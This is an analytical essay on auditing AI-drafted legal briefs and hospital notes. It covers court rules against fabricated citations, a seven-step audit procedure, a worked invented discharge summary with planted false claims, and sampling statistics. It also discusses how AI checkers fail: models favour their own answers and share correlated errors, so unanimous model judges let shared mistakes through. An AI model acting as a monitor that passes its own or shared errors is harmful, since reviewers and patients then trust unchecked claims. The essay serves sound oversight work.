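Lawyers who wrote briefs without AI did much of the reading needed to check their citations during research, because they found useful precedents by reading them. A lawyer who starts from an AI draft gets the citations without the reading, which then becomes a separate job at the end, often close to a deadline. Some of the time the draft saves is therefore time the lawyer would otherwise have spent checking that the cases support the brief's claims.

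The fines do little to change this calculation. A senior lawyer at a large firm may charge $2,500 for two or three hours' work, and reading the 30 cases would take longer than that. The embarrassment of a published opinion is probably a stronger deterrent, but only for a lawyer who expects someone to find the errors.

### Rules that ask for a promise

Several courts have tried to make signers more careful by requiring a further statement about AI. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Many of the thirteen comments it received from judges, professors and practitioners argued that the rule was unnecessary because lawyers already had a duty to give courts accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead (*Fletcher*,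 Fifth Circuit 2026).

The commenters were right that the certificate would have repeated an existing duty. In *Fletcher*, that duty and the reminder did not prevent 21 false statements, but the certificate might not have worked either. Hersh gave the court explanations it did not believe even after an order to show cause, so she might have signed the certificate anyway.

A federal court in North Carolina already had such a form. Its standing order required a lawyer or a supervised paralegal to check each authority for both the citation and "the accuracy of the proposition for which it is offered". Many rules leave out the second check. According to a ruling quoted by Spill, a lawyer signed the certificate and filed a brief that cited nonexistent cases. His signature made it easy to prove that he had made a false statement, but having to sign did not get him to look up the cases.

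The same order banned AI for research unless it was built into a standard database such as Westlaw. That exception would apparently have allowed CoCounsel, the Westlaw product that generated the fake quotations in *Farris*. A rule that classes some tools as safe can therefore give a lawyer false confidence in them.

Florida's rule of May 2026 requires lawyers to verify that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited", however they prepared it. The word "exist" plainly covers invented cases, but "accurately cited" is less clear. A lawyer could take it to mean only that the name, number and page are right, so a real case with a false account of its holding would pass. If a sentence of assurance is enough to comply, the rule adds only a promise that takes the signer almost no effort and that the reader has to trust.

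An explicit rule may do more for people without lawyers. They accounted for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library. Rule 11 applies to them too, but many have presumably never read it. A line on a court form telling them to look up every case they cite could prevent some honest mistakes, at least if they have access to a free database.

Other judges require disclosure. In May 2025 José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, began asking lawyers and self-represented litigants to identify which parts of a document AI had generated, name the tools, and certify that they had checked every citation. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* lists his order among several similar ones. In Delaware, another magistrate judge required a sworn version from one litigant who had relied on false sources, according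 to Ropes & Gray.

Disclosing AI use is more useful than a bare promise because it shows the reader which passages to check first. It might have helped most inside the legal team in *Lexos*, where only Seth knew that the citations came from ChatGPT. But disclosure depends on honesty, and it becomes less informative as AI use spreads. If every lawyer discloses that AI helped with every section, readers can't use the disclosures to tell risky passages from safe ones.

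Murph reports that the District of Columbia's courts make their staff responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI. Like a signature, this rule establishes who is to blame for an error. The confirmation step that Ontario's auditor recommended for AI scribes would do the same. Neither the rule nor the confirmation step requires the person to produce anything a colleague could inspect.

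Wingate's rule catches fabricated cases before signing because every cited case must be printed and attached to the draft, and a fabricated one would be missing. Finding and printing 30 judgments takes a clerk perhaps an hour, far less than reading them. The printouts prove that someone retrieved each case, but the judge still has to trust that the second clerk read the right pages.

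## An audit procedure assembled from the cases

A full audit would record which passage a reviewer compared with each claim and what the reviewer decided. Judge Wingate's staff now attach every cited case to a draft, but the attachments show neither. A law firm, hospital or government department could carry out a full audit in seven steps, though nobody has tested the whole sequence. The census of scribes' notes by Fox and colleagues comes closest, since it stored a verdict and supporting quotations for every error it reported.

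| Step | What the organisation does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the record | Saves dated copies of the judgments, chart or transcript | Proposal; the experiments all started from a record that was already fixed |
| 2. Split the document | Lists every claim and marks those the conclusion depends on | Researchers have tested splitting; the marking is a proposal |
| 3. Check existence, quotation and support | Runs the cheapest check first and stops at a failure | Tested, with the weakest results for support |
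| 4. Search for omissions | Lists the important facts in the record, then looks for each one in the document | Tested on scribes' notes, where it missed most omissions |
| 5. Refer disputes | Sends claims on which checkers disagree to a lawyer or clinician | Partly tested; the census used a third model |
| 6. Log the evidence | Stores the passage, the verdict and the checker's name for every claim, including those that pass | The census did this for errors; nobody has tested whether a log improves later drafts |
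| 7. Publish the rate | Reports the review standard beside it | Proposal, based on the measured effect of the standard |

The auditor marks the claims in step 2 by asking, for each one, whether the conclusion would still stand if that claim were false. A claim that combines several facts stays on the list as a separate claim, because the combination can be false even when each fact is true.

In step 4, the auditor should list the important facts before reading the document. Someone who has just read a fluent summary is likely to judge a fact's importance by whether the summary includes it.

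Step 5 will not always produce a clear answer. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. Their agreement was not much better than chance (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The log should therefore include each reviewer's verdict as well as the final one.

### A discharge summary with twelve claims

Suppose a hospital's drafting tool produces this summary for an invented patient:

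> (1) A 68-year-old woman came to hospital on 4 May with fever and a cough. (2) A chest X-ray showed pneumonia in her right lung. (3) She takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. (4) A haematology letter of 11 April reports a bleeding disorder. (5) Her cardiologist wrote on 2 March that she "no longer needs apixaban". (6) She received the antibiotic ceftriaxone by drip from 4 to 7 May. (7) Blood cultures grew no bacteria. (8) On 7 May the lung specialist advised a change to amoxicillin tablets. (9) On 8 May her lungs were clear on examination. (10) Her oxygen level that day was 96% without extra oxygen. (11) Her kidney tests were normal on 4 and 6 May. (12) She went home on 8 May. The plan is for her to stop apixaban, take amoxicillin for five days and have no further tests.

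Seven of the claims pass. The log entries for one of these and for the six failures might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence in the record | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Medicines list, 4 May: apixaban twice daily. Cardiologist's letter, 2 March: irregular heartbeat | Supported | None |
| 4 | The chart holds no such letter, and the haematology department has never seen her | Source does not exist | Delete; doctor to review the plan for apixaban |
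| 5 | Cardiologist's letter, 2 March: "continue apixaban long term" | Invented quotation | Delete; same review, urgent |
| 7 | The chart has no order or result, and the laboratory received no sample | Invented fact | Delete |
| 8 | Specialist's note, 7 May: change to tablets "once free of fever for 24 hours". Temperature at 10 pm that day: 38.6°C | Real source misdescribed | Doctor to review the discharge, urgent |
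| 9 | Ward note, 8 May: "feels much better". Nobody recorded an examination | Inference written up as an observation | Ask the doctor who saw her |
| None | X-ray report, 4 May: shadow in the left lung, "CT scan advised" | Omission | Add to the summary and arrange the scan |

An existence check would have caught only the missing letter. Adding a quotation check would also have caught claim 5, and adding a support check would have caught claims 7, 8 and 9. Only a search that starts from the chart would have found the shadow on the lung, which may be the chart's most important fact.

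An audit that stopped after the existence check would also have left the plan looking sound. It would have deleted claim 4, but claim 5 would still have made it seem that the cardiologist supported stopping apixaban. Claim 5 also fails, which leaves the decision with no support. The cardiologist actually advised continuing the drug, and stopping it could expose the patient to a stroke.

Only someone who was there can confirm claim 9. A doctor who did listen to the patient's lungs should add a signed and dated entry to the chart. The log should show both that the claim had no support when the tool wrote it and that the doctor later confirmed it. The hospital can then report five failures out of twelve claims under a strict standard or four under a lenient one, without repeating the audit. Fox and colleagues could compare review standards partly because they had stored each model's verdict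 separately.

The auditor counts the omission separately from both figures, because it is not a claim in the summary. If the auditor listed 15 important facts from the chart and the summary left out one, the omission rate is one in 15.

### How much a random sample can prove

One summary reveals little about how often the tool errs, and few hospitals can check every claim in every summary. Financial auditors have a similar problem with a company's transactions. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US listed companies, distinguishes two ways an audit can mislead. Sampling risk is the chance that the sample differs from the whole, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, such as a reviewer failing to recognise an error in the sample.

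If an audit finds no failures in *n* randomly chosen claims, and *n* is above 30, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For 300 claims with no failures, the limit is 1%, because if 1% of all claims were unsupported, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones in a row would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. One failure in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

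With a limit of 1% per claim, up to 11% of summaries could still contain an unsupported claim if each summary has twelve claims and errors are independent.

The rule also assumes that the sampled claims are independent, but claims from the same document usually are not. If *m* claims come from each document and their errors have a correlation of *r*, a sample of *n* claims is equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Suppose the 300 claims come from 25 summaries, with twelve claims from each, and the correlation is 0.2. The sample is then equivalent to about 94 independent claims, and the limit rises from 1% to 3.2%. Taking one claim from each of 300 summaries avoids the problem, but the reviewer has to open 300 charts.

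A larger sample does not reduce nonsampling risk. The PCAOB notes that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement. If reviewers recognise only 70% of unsupported claims, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the rate of such claims at 1.4% instead of 1%. An organisation can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors, along with claims it knows to be sound, among the claims it sends them.

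The published result could then give a buyer or patient far more information than an error rate alone. It could read: "We checked one random claim in each of 300 discharge summaries from November. Two clinicians counted a claim as an error unless the chart confirmed every part of it. Four claims failed (1.3%, upper limit 3%). In a separate test, the same clinicians caught 42 of 50 planted errors."

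### Most flags can be false alarms

Software can screen every claim instead of a sample, but it also flags sound claims, which someone then has to check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are fabricated, and the software catches 90% of fabricated claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It flags 18 of the 20 fabricated claims and 49 of the 980 sound ones, so only 18 of the 67 flagged claims, or 27%, are fabricated.

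Checking those flags is still a good use of a reviewer's time. At the 2.4 minutes per claim that clinicians needed in the VeriFact study, checking the 67 flags takes under three hours, while checking all 1,000 claims takes 40 hours. But a reviewer who has learned that most flags are false may dismiss the next one without opening the chart.

The problem gets worse as the drafting tool improves. If only two of the 1,000 claims are fabricated, the same checker flags about 52 claims, and about 50 of those flags are false. An organisation that upgrades its drafting tool may also need a more precise checker.

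Reducing false alarms can help more than raising the catch rate. In the original example, a perfect catch rate would find two more fabrications. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would leave about 28 flags, 18 of them correct, and reviewers would have good reason to take each one seriously.

The 933 unflagged claims contain the two remaining fabrications. A reviewer who picked unflagged claims at random would read about 311 on average to find the first. It makes more sense to check every claim that could change treatment or decide a case, whether or not the software flagged it. In hospital summaries, these include allergies, doses and reasons for stopping a drug. In briefs, they include quotations and the holdings that the argument depends on.

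Sampling by risk distorts the estimated error rate unless the auditor corrects for it. Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 claims a month. It checks all 1,000 high-risk claims and finds 40 failures, then checks 300 of the other 9,000 and finds three. Pooling the two samples gives 43 failures in 1,300 claims, or 3.3%. But three in 300 implies about 90 failures among the 9,000, so the estimate for the whole month is 130 in 10,000, or 1.3%.

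Some of the sample should always be random, because a list of risks contains only the errors somebody has thought of. In the census, the search pass with no assigned error type produced 196 of the 618 findings that survived review, or nearly a third. Some of these probably repeat errors that the targeted passes also found, but the share is large enough to justify checking beyond the list.

### Checkers that share the drafter's errors

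The arithmetic so far treats the checker as independent of the drafting tool. If both are language models, they may make the same mistakes, and the checker may miss more errors in real drafts than in tests with planted errors.

A model also tends to favour its own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, and then had each model rank all eight answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight models did this, even though the researchers hid which model wrote each answer. The effect appeared with and without a scoring rubric, and revealing the models' names reduced it only slightly. The study measured preference for whole answers, so it does not show how often a model would pass its own fabricated claim,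 but it is still a good reason not to use the drafting model as the only judge.

Using a different model as a reviewer helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer. A cheap model from another company did no better than the original one.

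Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often model judges make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two answers. The formula for claims from the same document also works for judges. Ten judges built from small open models had an average error correlation of 0.206, so they were worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

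The evidence is mixed on whether it matters which company made the judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with a correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within one. Adding small open models to a panel of leading ones roughly doubled the independent evidence, but the most accurate panel was still the three leading models alone. These correlations could differ for claims checked against a chart.

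An organisation should therefore not treat a unanimous vote of three models as three confirmations. Database lookups and text searches are more independent checks because they fail for different reasons than the models do, such as a missing judgment or a misplaced bracket. They cannot settle whether a source supports a claim, so a person should also read a random sample of the claims that every model accepted. If people see only the disputed claims, nobody will find the errors that the models share.

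### Keeping consultations long enough to audit them

Hospital charts and published judgments remain available for later checking, but a consultation recording may not. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need to keep them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. NHS England's suggested wording for patients omits this exception: "The recording will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate."

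Canadian guidance is similar. BLG (2026), a law firm's summary of provincial guidelines on AI scribes, includes limited retention and "summary-only records". In *PIPA and AI scribes*, British Columbia's privacy commissioner (OIPC) tells clinics not to keep a voice recording after transcription without a clear and reasonable purpose. The commissioner also calls for regular audits of the scribe's accuracy, partly because clinicians may grow complacent about reviewing its notes.

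Clinics have good reasons to delete recordings. A recording captures a patient's voice and remarks that no doctor would write down, so anyone who steals it learns far more than they would from the note. But if a clinic deletes everything but the note at sign-off, an auditor cannot later tell an invented allergy history from a real one, because the signature is the only evidence left that the note is right.

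A clinic could keep a small random sample of recordings and delete the rest. Both the English and the British Columbian rules seem to permit this, since monitoring accuracy is a specific purpose. The software should pick the sample at sign-off, so that doctors cannot take more care over the notes that auditors will see. The clinic would have to change what it tells patients, because a promise to delete every recording at sign-off would be false. It should keep the audio as well as the transcript, since a misheard drug name will be wrong in both the transcript and the note.

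The sample size depends on how precise the result has to be. Checking one claim from each of 300 recordings gives the 1% limit if none fails. Checking five claims from each of 60 recordings, with a correlation of 0.2, gives a limit of 1.8%. A clinic with 1,000 consultations a month would keep 30% of its recordings in the first case and 6% in the second. Keeping fewer recordings is probably better because patients and privacy officers are more likely to accept it. After the audit, the clinic can delete the audio and keep only the log, with its short quotations.

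### Confidential files, closed databases and cost

A law firm cannot freely send a client's file to an outside company's model, and a hospital has similar limits on charts. Looking up a judgment reveals little, since the search contains only a name and a number. To check claims about the file or the chart, an organisation can run an open model on its own computers. VeriFact used an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, though a newer commercial model might judge better. The log needs the same protection as the record, because it puts sensitive passages next to the drafter's mistakes.

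A drafter with a Westlaw subscription can partly solve the problem of closed legal databases by attaching every cited judgment for auditors who don't have access. The auditor should still use a source the drafter does not control to confirm that each case exists, because Mata's lawyers filed copies of their cases, and the copies were fake. If no free source has the judgment, the log entry should stay at "not found" until someone with database access has checked.

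Most of the cost is reviewers' time. At VeriFact's pace, one clinician needs 12 hours to check 300 claims, and two clinicians who check them separately need 24 hours in total. Claims from 300 different charts would take longer, because VeriFact's reviewers checked many claims per chart and didn't have to read a new chart for each one. Model checks are cheap by comparison, since the census cost less than a dollar a note. An organisation that cannot afford the full procedure every month could check its high-risk claims continuously and run the random sample every quarter.

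### When to repeat the audit

An audit measures the tool as it was when it produced the sampled documents. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested, so they could only date the notes. A hospital in the same position would not know if its vendor replaced the model a week after the audit. OIPC recommends that clinics require vendors to ask permission before updating a scribe. A hospital with that requirement in its contract could audit a new sample after every update.

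No official guidance settles how often to audit between updates. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found few validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use. Their report from the US standards institute NIST, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, lists how often to monitor and how to balance automatic and human checks as open questions.

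English hospitals, at least, can record the results in a hazard log. NHS England tells organisations that adopt a scribe to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep such a log under a standard called DCB0160. The log lists the ways a product could harm patients and what the organisation does about each one. An audit could supply counts for hazards such as "false reason to stop a drug", whose likelihood the officer would otherwise have to guess.

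A companion standard, DCB0129, requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks and maintain safety documents, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Both standards may change soon. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. A revised DCB0129 could require each manufacturer to report an error rate under a common review standard, so that hospitals could compare products before buying.
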